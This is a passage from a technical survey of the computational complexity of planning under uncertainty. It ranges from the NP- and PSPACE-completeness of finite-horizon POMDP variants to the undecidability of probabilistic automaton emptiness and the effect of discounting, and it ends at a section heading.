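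Finding the best policy of that restricted kind is easier in the worst case, assuming NP ≠ PSPACE. Bovy and colleagues explain that the threshold problem becomes NP-complete if the agent may use only the current observation and the time, or those plus a number of memory states polynomial in the size of the problem. Such a policy fits in a short table, which serves as a certificate. But it may do worse than the best unrestricted policy, as it does in the example.

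The construction also produces the exponential growth in beliefs that makes exact solving difficult. The agent never learns anything about which clause is hidden, so its belief at any stage depends only on which clauses are true so far. A solver could therefore merge histories that have made the same clauses true. With 10 clauses, this leaves at most 1,024 distinct beliefs at each stage, however many variables the formula has, but with hundreds of clauses, nearly every history may lead to a different belief, and merging would save little.

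This problem is hard even without much of what complicates real planning problems. The agent has two actions, the only nonzero reward comes at the end, and every probability is 0, 1, 1/2 or $1/m$. None of the agent's actions can reveal the hidden clause, so the difficulty does not come from deciding whether information is worth gathering, as in the tiger problem. The difficulty also does not require a long horizon, since a run is always shorter than the list of states.

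Replacing expected reward with a more cautious criterion would not avoid this hardness either. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) study POMDPs in which an adversary can vary the transition probabilities within limits. For finite horizons, they find that the threshold problem is PSPACE-hard for expected reward and for three risk-sensitive measures, one of which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected reward. The same reduction from QSAT works for all four because a policy that never incurs a penalty has a value of exactly zero on each measure, while any policy that sometimes incurs one has a value below zero.

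### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem makes planning intractable only if P ≠ PSPACE, and the separations proved so far are much weaker. *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*, an entry in an online list of open problems last checked in August 2026, lists a 2025 theorem by Ryan Williams as the record. He proved that a standard model of computation can carry out any $t$-step computation using memory of order $\sqrt{t\log t}$.

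It follows that some problems solvable with memory proportional to the input length $n$ require nearly $n^2$ steps. Because $n^2$ is still polynomial, this gap does not separate P from PSPACE. If the memory in Williams's theorem could be reduced below every fixed power of $t$, even $t^{0.01}$, that would prove P ≠ PSPACE. The entry describes separations of that kind as far beyond current techniques.

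The theorem does not show how often hard POMDPs arise in practice. The POMDPs in the proof encode logical formulas, and a robot that delivers parcels may never face anything like them. Lusena and colleagues expect existing algorithms to be both fast and close to optimal on many instances, but unless P = PSPACE, no algorithm can be both on every instance.

The reduction also reveals little about approximate planning. Suppose a false formula has $u$ "for all" variables. Whatever the agent does, at least one of the $2^u$ sequences of coin flips leaves at least one of the $m$ clauses false, so its expected cost is at least

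$$\frac{1}{m\,2^u}.$$

In the example, $m=2$ and $u=1$, so the bound equals the 1/4 in the table. The gap also makes the strict version of the threshold problem hard, because the formula is true if and only if some policy has a value above $-1/(m2^u)$.

But the gap shrinks exponentially as the formula grows. With 50 clauses and 20 "for all" variables, a false formula might lower the agent's expected utility by as little as one part in 52 million. A planner accurate to within 0.01 could not distinguish that from zero, so the reduction does not rule out a fast planner with that accuracy. Brice and colleagues used a gap of this kind to prove that approximate planning is PSPACE-hard, but the proof works only because they let the permitted error shrink exponentially too. Ruling out coarser approximations requires a different reduction. Lusena and colleagues built one by chaining together many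 copies of a similar POMDP, which widens the gap.

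## What makes the problem easier or harder

The POMDPs in the PSPACE-completeness proof combine a clause the agent cannot see, coin flips during the run, and observations of how the coins land. Removing any one of these makes planning easier. If the agent can see the clause, the problem is an MDP, and its threshold problem is in P. If there are no coin flips, or the agent cannot observe how they land, the threshold problem is in NP. Other changes make planning harder, and some make it provably intractable.

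### What the agent observes

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning in an MDP is P-complete. Dividing the work among many processors therefore probably can't speed up planning much, although it can if actions have no random effects.

Planning in a blind MDP, where a plan is just a list of actions, is NP-complete. Satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, reduces to it: a formula with only "exists" variables turns into a blind MDP in which the agent must pick values that make every clause true.

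A POMDP with deterministic dynamics, where chance affects only the starting state, is also NP-complete. Under a deterministic policy, each starting state leads to exactly one run, so at most $|S|$ histories can occur at any step. The part of the policy that matters therefore fits in a table with at most $|S|H$ entries.

Bovy and colleagues also study agents that see the state only some of the time. If every observation either reveals the state or is blank, the problem is NP-complete. Once the state is revealed, the agent is certain of it, so nothing earlier matters. Until the next revelation, the agent's only new information is its own actions, which a deterministic policy fixes in advance. The policy therefore needs only three inputs: the last state revealed, when it was revealed and the current time. With 48 states and 20 steps, the policy fits in a table of about 10,000 entries.

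The problem becomes PSPACE-hard if the observations between revelations can carry partial information. Two possible signals can form more than a million sequences in 20 steps, and the best action may depend on the whole sequence. The proof modifies the POMDP built from a QSAT formula so that the true state is revealed with probability 1/2 at each step. A policy with zero expected cost must succeed even if the state is never revealed, so it must still be a winning strategy for the formula. The argument depends on exact optimality. Over 42 steps, the chance of no revelation is about one in four trillion, so a policy that failed only in that case would have an expected cost close to zero.

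### The description of the model

These results assume that the input lists every state, but many models describe a state by the values of variables. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk) gives the example of building a sand castle, with two on-off variables, "moat" and "castle", and two actions. Digging produces a moat half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. A small decision tree gives the effect of each action on each variable, so the model needs four trees. With 30 variables it would need 30 trees per action, while a full transition table would have $2^{60}$ entries per action, more than a billion billion.

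A planner can still solve the MDP by writing out the full table, but this takes time exponential in the length of the short description. Littman and colleagues report that the problem is EXP-complete even though the agent sees every variable. Since P ≠ EXP, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if P = NP. Lusena and colleagues report that even getting within a fixed amount of the optimum is EXP-hard. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) identifies compact descriptions as one source of hardness, along with limited observation and the type of policy.

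This kind of hardness also occurs in controlling a network of queues, a problem that engineers had worked on for decades. The controller decides which customer each server takes next and where some customers go afterwards. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994) proved in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* that doing this optimally is EXP-complete. The number of ways to arrange the customers grows exponentially with the size of the network's description. The proof uses the network to simulate a computer with limited memory, in which some steps are free choices and others are coin flips. Such machines can solve every problem in EXP if they have enough time.

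Planning over a polynomial number of steps in a compactly described MDP is PSPACE-complete, even though the agent sees the full state. A compact model can track every clause with its own variable, whereas the QSAT construction draws one clause and hides it. Some policy is then certain to make every clause true if and only if the quantified formula is true.

Compact descriptions also make it hard for an agent to compute its belief. When the model lists its states, applying Bayes' rule takes about $|S|^2$ multiplications. With $n$ on-off variables, a belief covers $2^n$ states. A Bayesian network avoids listing them by giving the probabilities of each variable conditional on the few variables that directly affect it, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing other probabilities exactly from such a network is NP-hard. One way to show this is to build a network with a fair coin for each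 variable of a logical formula and a final node that is true when the formula is. The probability that this node is true is above zero if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* lists both hardness results among the reasons to simplify such models. Suppose a program could estimate any conditional probability with an error below 1/2. For a satisfiable formula, it could estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the real probability is above zero, so some satisfying assignment makes the variable true. If the estimate is lower, some satisfying assignment makes it false. Fixing that value and repeating this for the other variables would solve the satisfiability problem.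 Both hardness results concern worst cases, and *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that exact inference takes less than exponential time for certain classes of network.

### The kind of policy

Requiring the policy to fit in a small table, with few memory states, lowers the finite-horizon problem for POMDPs to NP-complete. Requiring it to be a short program that can read the whole history lowers the complexity less. Mundhenk showed in *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) that even calculating the expected reward of such a policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. A typical PP problem is to determine whether a computation outputs "yes" for most outcomes of a series of coin flips. A planner can evaluate a table by tracking the probability of each combination of state and memory state from one step to the next, but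 a program may treat each of exponentially many histories differently. Finding the best short program is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems whose certificates take a PP computation to check.

With an infinite horizon and discounting, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-complete if the policy depends only on the latest observation or has a polynomial number of memory states. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, explain that a planner can guess such a policy and evaluate it by solving linear equations. They prove that finding the best randomized policy is NP-hard and in PSPACE, but nobody has shown that this problem is in NP.

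One obstacle is that the best action probabilities may be irrational numbers. Suppose an agent without observations or memory is equally likely to be in either of two rooms. Each room has its own exit action, and until the agent leaves, each step carries a penalty of 1 in the first room or 2 in the second. If the agent always chose the same action, it might never get out. Without discounting, its best policy is to choose randomly between the first and second rooms' exit actions in the ratio 1 to √2, for an expected total penalty of about 2.91. With memory, it could try the second room's exit action and then the first's, for a total penalty of 2.

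Limiting memory can make an undecidable problem decidable. No algorithm can always determine whether an agent in a POMDP, given unlimited time, can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem becomes NP-complete if the policy may use only a fixed number of memory states. Determining whether such a policy can succeed with a specific probability, such as 0.9, is complete for ∃ℝ, a class between NP and PSPACE. It contains the problems that reduce to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

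### Uncertainty about the model

An agent might see the state perfectly but not know which of several MDPs it is in. If it assigns a prior probability to each, it faces a POMDP. Each hidden state combines the visible state with the true model, which never changes, so $n$ models give $n|S|$ hidden states. The agent learns about the model by watching what its actions do, and an experiment can be worthwhile even if it lowers immediate reward, as listening does in the tiger problem.

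Bovy and colleagues point out that a mixture of blind MDPs is another blind MDP, and the same is true of deterministic POMDPs. Adding a prior over models therefore keeps those problems in NP. A mixture of MDPs is generally not an MDP, so an agent that could plan easily if it knew the model may find planning hard when it has only a prior over models.

A more cautious agent uses no prior and seeks the policy with the best expected reward in the worst model. It may need to randomize, which never helps in an ordinary POMDP. In an example from Brice and colleagues, one action earns 1 in the first of two environments and nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. Either action alone guarantees nothing, while a coin flip between them guarantees an expected reward of 1/2. With $n$ models, the agent never has to randomize among more than $n$ deterministic policies, which helps to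 keep the worst-case problem for POMDPs in PSPACE. The best guarantee also equals the value of the best policy under the least favourable prior:

$$\max_\pi\min_i V_i^\pi=\min_p\max_\pi\sum_i p_iV_i^\pi.$$

For MDPs, this caution raises the complexity from P-complete to PSPACE-complete. Bovy and colleagues prove this even for models that differ only in the labels by which the agent recognizes states. They give each clause of a formula its own set of labels and rotate the sets from one model to the next. Any label could then belong to any clause, so the agent again has to choose values without knowing which clause matters.

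In worst-case planning, more memory can make the best policy easier to find. If a blind agent remembers nothing but the time, it has to randomize separately at each step, and finding its best policy is ∃ℝ-complete. If there are $n$ models and the agent has at least $n$ memory states, it can randomly pick one of $n$ action sequences at the start and remember which it picked, and the problem becomes NP-complete. Bovy and colleagues show that the problem is still ∃ℝ-complete if the guaranteed number of memory states is only a fixed fraction of the number of models, even 99%.

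### Several agents with separate observations

Planning is NEXP-complete when two or more agents share a goal but each has its own observations. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved this in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* for horizons shorter than the number of states, even if the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. Since P ≠ NEXP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem. If EXP ≠ NEXP, as most theorists believe, no exponential-time algorithm can solve it either.

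The memory-saving search for one agent fails with two because the planner can't finish one branch and erase it. The first agent's action after a given history has to suit every history the second might have had, and vice versa. A joint policy is still a certificate of at most exponential length, so the problem is in NEXP.

The hardness proof of Bernstein and colleagues uses a board that must be covered with tiles, under rules about which tiles may be adjacent. The input gives the board's width in binary, so 20 digits describe a board about a million squares wide. The environment assigns each of the two agents a random square, and each agent must name a tile for its square without knowing the other agent's square. The agents incur a penalty if they name different tiles for the same square or tiles that break the rules for adjacent squares. To be sure of avoiding the penalty, both must follow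 a single valid tiling of the whole board. The board has too many squares for the state to record which ones were assigned, so the agents must later repeat their locations digit by digit, while the environment secretly checks one digit from each.

If the agents could share their observations at every step, they could plan as a single agent, and the problem would be PSPACE-complete.

### Independent and restless bandits

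A model with exponentially many states can still be easy to solve if its parts barely interact. In a multi-armed bandit problem, the agent chooses one of several options, called arms, at each step. Each arm has its own visible state, and only the chosen arm gives a reward and changes state. Ten arms with ten states each have ten billion joint states.

With an infinite horizon and discounting, the agent can nonetheless act optimally by calculating a number for each arm separately and playing the arm with the largest. This number is the Gittins index, which *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes as the highest discounted average reward that the arm can provide if the agent chooses the best time to stop playing it:

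$$g(x)=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}.$$

Here $x$ is the arm's current state, $r_t$ is its reward on the play at step $t$, and $\tau$ is a stopping time that may depend on what the agent has seen.

Suppose an untried arm is equally likely to yield 1 on every play or 0 on every play, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent should play it once and stop if it yields 0. The expected discounted reward is 5 and the expected discounted number of plays is 5.5, so the index, which is their ratio, is about 0.91. The agent should try this arm before one that always yields 0.9, even though the untried arm's average reward is only 0.5. *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains the general idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

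The method works because an arm doesn't change while the agent isn't using it. The agent can return to it later and find the same opportunities, so an arm's index doesn't depend on the other arms. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) points out that a single table of indices can be used for trials with any number of treatments.

In a restless bandit problem, the other arms keep changing while the agent plays one. An arm that looks less urgent now may deteriorate before the agent returns to it, so the best choice can depend on the states of all the arms. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete even without randomness. Peter Whittle had proposed a substitute index in 1988. Fu and Moran (2026), in *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits*, note that Whittle's index approaches optimality as the number of arms grows,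 but only under an extra condition.

### The cases compared

Except where noted, the horizon is finite, the input lists every state, and the policy may use the whole history.

| Feature | Case | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | State visible (MDP) | P-complete |
| | No observations (blind MDP) | NP-complete |
| | Deterministic dynamics | NP-complete |
| | State sometimes revealed, otherwise blank | NP-complete |
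| | State sometimes revealed, other observations in between | PSPACE-complete |
| | General POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Description | MDP described by variables, polynomial horizon | PSPACE-complete |
| | MDP described by variables, no such limit | EXP-complete |
| Policy (POMDP) | Small table | NP-complete |
| | Short program that reads the history | NP^PP-complete |
| | Infinite discounted horizon, deterministic and memoryless | NP-complete |
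| | Infinite discounted horizon, randomized and memoryless | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Worst of several models | Blind MDPs | NP-complete |
| | MDPs or POMDPs | PSPACE-complete |
| | POMDPs, policy uses only current observation and time | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Number of agents | Two or more with separate observations | NEXP-complete |
| Bandits | Independent arms, infinite discounted horizon | Polynomial time, using the Gittins index |
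| | Restless arms | PSPACE-complete |

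## Unlimited horizons: a proof that no algorithm exists

With a finite horizon, a planner with enough time can always find the best plan by trying them all. With an unlimited horizon, there are infinitely many plans, so this search may never end. If the agent also gets no observations and doesn't discount later rewards, no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability.

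Planning without observations is undecidable over an unlimited horizon, even though it is easier than planning with observations over a finite one. It is a special case of the general POMDP problem, so the general problem is undecidable over an unlimited horizon too.

### A plan as a string of actions

Suppose a robot without sensors has to reach its charging dock. It is given the probability of starting in each of several places, and its motors sometimes fail. It can carry out any number of movement commands before it stops, and it succeeds if it stops at the dock. Because the robot receives no information on the way, its plan is a string of commands.

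Automata theorists had studied this model since 1963, when Michael Rabin introduced it as the probabilistic finite automaton. The automaton reads a string of letters, and each letter moves it at random from its current state to another. It accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) identifies these automata with blind MDPs.

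Let $b_0$ be the starting distribution, let $M_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$, and let $f$ be a column with a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state. The string $a_1a_2\dots a_m$ then succeeds with probability

$$b_0^{\top}M_{a_1}M_{a_2}\cdots M_{a_m}f.$$

The automaton's emptiness problem is to determine whether the set of strings with a success probability above a threshold $\lambda$ is empty.

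A planner can check any single string by multiplying matrices. It can also check all strings in order of length, and it will eventually find a good enough one if any exists. If none exists, the search goes on forever. The planner could stop safely if it knew a limit on how long the shortest good enough string could be. No program can calculate such a limit from the description of the problem, because the emptiness problem is undecidable.

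### Matching words

The proof starts from the Post Correspondence Problem, a puzzle that the logician Emil Post described in 1946. The solver has a list of word pairs and can use them in any order, as often as necessary. The first word of each chosen pair goes in an upper row and the second in a lower row. The aim is to make the two rows spell the same string of letters.

Suppose the list contains two pairs, (a, ab) and (ba, a). Placing pair 1 before pair 2 gives "a" and "ba" in the upper row and "ab" and "a" in the lower row. Both rows spell "aba", so the puzzle has a solution. In the opposite order, the rows spell "baa" and "aab", which don't match.

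No algorithm can solve every such puzzle, because the pairs can encode the run of a computer program. In the standard encoding, the first pair puts the program's starting configuration in the lower row only. To copy this configuration into the upper row, the solver must use pairs that also add the next configuration to the lower row. The upper row therefore stays one configuration behind until the program halts, when special pairs let it catch up, so the puzzle has a solution if and only if the program halts.

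### Words as decimals

The proof below follows Rote's 2025 construction in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*. Rote codes each word as a decimal number, writing 11 for "a" and 12 for "b", so "aba" becomes 0.111211. Joining two words is then simple arithmetic. Appending "ba" to "a" means shifting 0.1211 two places to the right and adding it to 0.11.

Matrix multiplication can carry out this operation. Write $0.v$ for the decimal that codes the word $v$, and $|v|$ for its number of digits. Then

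$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.v&10^{-|v|}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.u&10^{-|u|}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.vu&10^{-|v|-|u|}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Rote uses larger, six-by-six matrices that also encode the lower word $w$, the square of each decimal and the product of the two decimals. Each pair of words has its own matrix. Multiplying the matrices for a sequence of pairs gives the matrix for the two rows that the sequence spells.

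These six-by-six matrices hold everything needed to compare the rows. With suitable starting and final vectors, the matrix product gives

$$q(v,w)=-(0.v-0.w)^2+\frac{10^{-2|v|}}{99}.$$

This number is positive if the two words match and negative if they don't. When they match, the first term is zero and only the small positive term remains.

When the two words don't match, the squared difference is always larger than the positive term. If one word is the beginning of the other, the longer word has at least one more letter, so the decimals differ by at least $0.11\times10^{-|v|}$. The squared difference is then at least $0.0121\times10^{-2|v|}$, while the positive term is about $0.0101\times10^{-2|v|}$. If the words differ at some earlier letter, the decimals differ by more than $0.5\times10^{-|v|}$, so the margin is wider.

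For pair 1 alone, the decimals are 0.11 and 0.1112. They differ by 0.0012, and the square of the difference is $1.44\times10^{-6}$. The positive term is $10^{-4}/99$, or about $1.01\times10^{-6}$, so $q$ is about $-4.3\times10^{-7}$. The table compares this with other sequences.

| Pairs used | Upper row | Lower row | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | ab | $-4.3\times10^{-7}$ |
| 2 | ba | a | $-1.2\times10^{-4}$ |
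| 1, 1 | aa | abab | $-1.2\times10^{-8}$ |
| 2, 1 | baa | aab | $-1.0\times10^{-4}$ |
| 1, 2 | aba | aba | $+1.0\times10^{-14}$ |

Since $q$ is never zero, a sequence has $q>0$ exactly when it has $q\ge0$. The strict and non-strict versions of the final threshold question are therefore both undecidable.

### Turning the numbers into probabilities

The calculation now has the same form as the success probability of a plan: a starting vector, a matrix for each action and a final vector. But the rows of the matrices don't sum to 1, so the matrices are not yet tables of probabilities, and the starting vector contains negative numbers. Rote fixes both problems in stages without changing the sign of $q$.

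A change of coordinates makes every column sum to 1, and a seventh state makes every row sum to 1 as well. Some entries are still negative. Rote removes the negative entries by mixing each matrix $C$ with the matrix $J$, whose entries are all 1/7:

$$D=0.99\,J+0.01\,C.$$

The entries of $C$ are never below −5, so every entry of $D$ is positive. $J$ represents a jump to a uniformly random state. If we expand a product of $m$ such mixtures, every term that contains a $J$ vanishes, because the starting weights sum to zero and a random jump spreads their total evenly across the states. This leaves only the product of the original matrices, multiplied by $0.01^m$.

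The starting weights must also become probabilities. Rote adds 2 to each of the seven weights and divides by 14, which makes them all positive with a sum of 1. This adds exactly 1/7 to the final result. A plan of $m$ actions therefore succeeds with probability

$$\frac17+\frac{0.01^m}{14}\,q(v,w),$$

which is above 1/7 if and only if the plan spells a match.

One loophole remains because an empty plan trivially produces two matching empty rows. Rote closes it by using puzzles in which every solution must begin with a particular pair, then applying that pair's matrix to the starting distribution in advance and removing the corresponding action. An algorithm for the emptiness problem would then solve all of these puzzles, which is impossible.

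In the two-pair example, the plan 1, 2 beats the threshold by about $7\times10^{-20}$. Each action reduces the plan's influence on the outcome by a factor of 100, so every plan with at least one action has a success probability within one ten-millionth of 1/7. An agent willing to accept such a small loss could choose its actions at random. This proof rules out an exact planner, but ruling out an approximate one takes more work.

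### How small the world can be

The planning problem is undecidable even in a simple world. Turlough Neary proved in 2015 that the word puzzle is undecidable with only five pairs, and Rote found and corrected an error in the proof. If one of the five pairs sets the starting distribution, the resulting planning problem has four actions and seven states.

With a different set of puzzles, the world can stay exactly the same from one puzzle to the next. Yuri Matiyasevich and Géraud Sénizergues constructed an undecidable set of puzzles with seven pairs each, and later work showed that only the upper word of the first pair has to vary, while the other 13 words can stay the same. The first pair affects only the starting distribution, so the other six pairs give six actions whose transition probabilities are the same for every puzzle.

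Even a planner written specially for this one world would therefore fail for some starting distributions. The seven starting probabilities can encode an unlimited amount of information because they are fractions that can have any number of digits. Rote proves that such a world exists but leaves writing out its transition probabilities as an exercise.

Rote also considers automata that give a reward depending on the state in which the agent stops. For these, the question is undecidable with only six states, even if the agent's world (the transitions and the starting distribution) is fixed and only its utilities (the six rewards) vary.

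| States | Actions | What varies between problems |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Transitions and starting distribution |
| 7 | 6 | Starting distribution |
| 18 | 2 | Transitions and starting distribution |
| 28 | 2 | Starting distribution |
| 6 | 5 | Rewards for stopping in each state |

These counts leave out the one or two extra states needed to represent what happens after the agent stops. Volker Claus proved that an algorithm can solve the emptiness problem for automata with two states. It is unknown whether one exists for sizes between two states and those in the table, and Rote expects that proving impossibility for fewer than six states would take a completely different approach.

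### Three proofs and their history

In 1969, Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda published the first proof that the emptiness problem is undecidable, also starting from Post's puzzle. Azaria Paz reproduced it in a 1971 book. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) reports that later authors have almost always credited the result to Paz, although his book credits Nasu and Honda.

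Claus gave a second proof in 1981 using products of integer matrices, and showed that nine states are enough. The paper was largely forgotten, and other researchers rediscovered and improved its results in the 2000s. Rote's seven-state construction belongs to the same line of work but uses decimal fractions from the start, which makes it easier to turn the matrices into probabilities.

Anne Condon and Richard Lipton found an independent proof in 1989 while studying interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited memory questions a powerful prover. They built on ideas Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1981. Their proof needs many more states, but it creates a wide gap between success and failure.

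In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999), Madani, Hanks and Condon applied the automaton result to planning and to POMDPs with infinite horizons. Their longer journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), answered a question about infinite horizons that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis left open in their 1987 article.

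### Checking a computation with coin flips

The proof by Condon and Lipton uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a finite set of internal states and two counters that hold whole numbers. At each step, the machine checks which counters are zero, then may raise or lower each counter by 1 and change its internal state. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that these machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can determine which of them halt.

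In the planning problem, the agent's actions write out a computation by the machine from start to halt. The agent writes each counter value as a block of identical symbols, so a value of 5 takes five symbols. The environment can check that the computation begins correctly, follows the machine's instructions and ends in the halting state. It cannot directly check that each counter value follows from the previous one, because the values can be arbitrarily large and the environment has a fixed number of states.

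Instead, the environment uses coin flips to compare the lengths of two blocks. Call the lengths $i$ and $j$. Two imaginary players, Same and Different, have two coins each:

- Different flips one coin twice for each symbol in the first block and the other coin twice for each symbol in the second.
- Same flips both coins once for every symbol in either block.

A player wins if at least one of their coins lands heads every time and neither of the other player's coins does. Otherwise, the comparison is undecided.

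If the blocks have equal lengths, all four coins get the same number of flips, and the players are equally likely to win. If the lengths are 3 and 15, one of Different's coins gets only six flips, so it has a 1 in 64 chance of landing heads every time. Each of Same's coins gets 18 flips, so its chance is 1 in 262,144. Different is therefore at least 2,048 times as likely to win as Same.

Lengths that are closer together would give Different less of an advantage. The environment therefore also tracks the difference between the lengths modulo 12, and Different wins automatically if that difference isn't a multiple of 12. Any other unequal lengths must differ by at least 12, which gives Different an advantage of at least 2,048 to 1.

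A whole computation involves many comparisons. The environment records a "correct" verdict if Same wins all of them, an "incorrect" verdict if Different wins all of them, and no verdict otherwise. For a genuine halting computation, the two verdicts are equally likely. If the computation contains even one error in a counter, "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct".

Verdicts are extremely rare, so the agent has to repeat the computation many times. It succeeds if it gets a "correct" verdict before ten "incorrect" ones. If the computation is genuine, the first ten verdicts are all "incorrect" with probability 1 in 1,024, so with enough repetitions the agent succeeds with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every computation the agent can present contains an error, and no plan succeeds with probability above 0.01.

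The best success probability is therefore above 0.99 if the machine halts and at most 0.01 if it doesn't. Changing the number of verdicts and the modulus can bring these bounds as close to 1 and 0 as desired. A program that always estimates the best success probability as 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. Any algorithm that guaranteed a smaller maximum error could determine which machines halt, so no such algorithm exists.

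The plans in this proof are very long. Rote estimates that the agent needs about $5\times4^{m^2}$ repetitions for a computation of $m$ steps, which is about $8\times10^{60}$ for ten steps. The result depends on letting the agent continue for any finite length of time with no penalty for delay.

### Widening a small gap

Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj found in 2010 that the tiny differences in proofs that use Post's puzzle can also produce a wide gap. Fijalkow gives a short version of the argument. Suppose an automaton accepts a string with probability $x$, and we want to know whether $x$ can exceed 1/2. A larger automaton plays repeated rounds, and in each one a fair coin flip first sends it left or right.

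The agent then performs the string $n$ times. On the left, the automaton stays where it is with probability $x$ after each performance, and on the right with probability $1-x$. If it leaves its side, the round is void. If it is still on the left at the end of the round, the agent wins, and if it is still on the right, the agent loses. The odds of winning a round that isn't void are

$$\left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)^n.$$

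If $x=0.501$, these odds are nearly even for one performance but about 55 to 1 for 1,000 performances. Most rounds are void, but the agent has unlimited time to play more. It can bring its overall chance of success as close to 1 as it likes by increasing both $n$ and the number of rounds. If no string has $x$ above 1/2, losing a round is always at least as likely as winning it, so the agent's overall chance is at most 1/2.

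This argument needs a string that strictly exceeds the threshold. Rote points out that Fijalkow's proof makes an invalid step from the non-strict question to the strict one. Rote's own construction doesn't need that step because $q$ is never zero. Combining this construction with a generalized form of the amplification gives a 15-state automaton with six actions. Its success probability either can be brought arbitrarily close to 1 or always stays below a limit chosen in advance, which can be any small positive number. No algorithm can always determine which.

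### Total reward and average reward

These results carry over to expected utility if the agent has a "stop" action. Stopping in an accepting state takes the agent to a permanent goal state, and stopping anywhere else takes it to a permanent dead end. If the agent earns a reward of 1 on entering the goal and nothing otherwise, its expected total reward equals its probability of success.

If the agent instead maximizes its long-run average reward per step, the goal state can give a reward of 1 on every step. An agent that takes a million steps to reach it still averages 1 in the long run, because the delay becomes negligible over unlimited time. The expected average reward again equals the probability of success. The coin-flip proof therefore shows that the problem is undecidable under both criteria, and that no algorithm can even roughly approximate the best value. Madani and colleagues also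 proved undecidability for an agent that tries to avoid certain states.

The threshold problem remains undecidable even when the agent is more cautious about risk. Latha and colleagues proved this for total and average reward under the three risk-sensitive measures they studied. In their construction, the agent's total or average reward is either zero or a fixed positive amount. Each measure therefore depends only on the probability of success, and they choose the amount so that a higher probability never lowers the measure. They then set a threshold between the measure's values in the halting and non-halting cases.

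Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026) note in *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* that a policy with finite memory can come as close as desired to the best long-run average in any POMDP. An algorithm can find the best average achievable with a given number of memory states. But no algorithm can calculate how many memory states are enough, because a planner could use that number to approximate the best average, which no algorithm can do for every POMDP.

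Algorithms can still approximate the long-run average for some restricted classes of POMDPs. Chatterjee and colleagues describe one such class, and *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) describes another. Discounting also makes approximation possible, because it reduces the value of a success that takes an enormous number of steps.

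## What discounting changes, and which cases can be decided

Discounting makes distant rewards count for little. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.60 if it comes ten steps from now and 0.006 if it comes a hundred steps from now. A planner can therefore ignore everything after some step and solve the finite problem that remains, with an error that can be bounded in advance. This makes the best discounted value computable to any precision, which is impossible for total or average reward. Still, no algorithm can always determine whether the best discounted value exceeds a given number.

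### Cutting off the future

Suppose no reward is larger than $R$ in absolute value. If the planner counts only the first $N$ steps, the rewards it leaves out can change the discounted total by at most

$$\varepsilon_N=\sum_{t=N}^{\infty}\gamma^tR=\frac{\gamma^N R}{1-\gamma}.$$

This holds for every policy, so the best value over $N$ steps, $V_N$, is within $\varepsilon_N$ of the best value over unlimited time, $V^*$. The planner can find $V_N$ by backward induction over beliefs, multiplying the value of the next belief by $\gamma$ at each step.

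If rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, the bound is $20\times0.95^N$. This is 0.0101 for 148 steps and 0.0096 for 149, so a planner has to look 149 steps ahead to keep the error within 0.01. Each further decimal place of accuracy adds about 45 steps. The same 0.01 limit requires 917 steps if $\gamma=0.99$ and 11,508 if $\gamma=0.999$. Larger rewards have less effect than a higher discount factor. In the tiger problem, where the worst penalty is 100, the limit requires 238 steps if $\gamma=0.95$.

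The calculation also produces a nearly optimal policy, in which the agent follows the best $N$-step policy and then acts arbitrarily. If rewards are never negative, the agent loses at most $\varepsilon_N$ compared with an optimal policy. Solving a 149-step problem is a finite task, though it may take far more time than anyone has.

### Why the strict threshold problem stays undecidable

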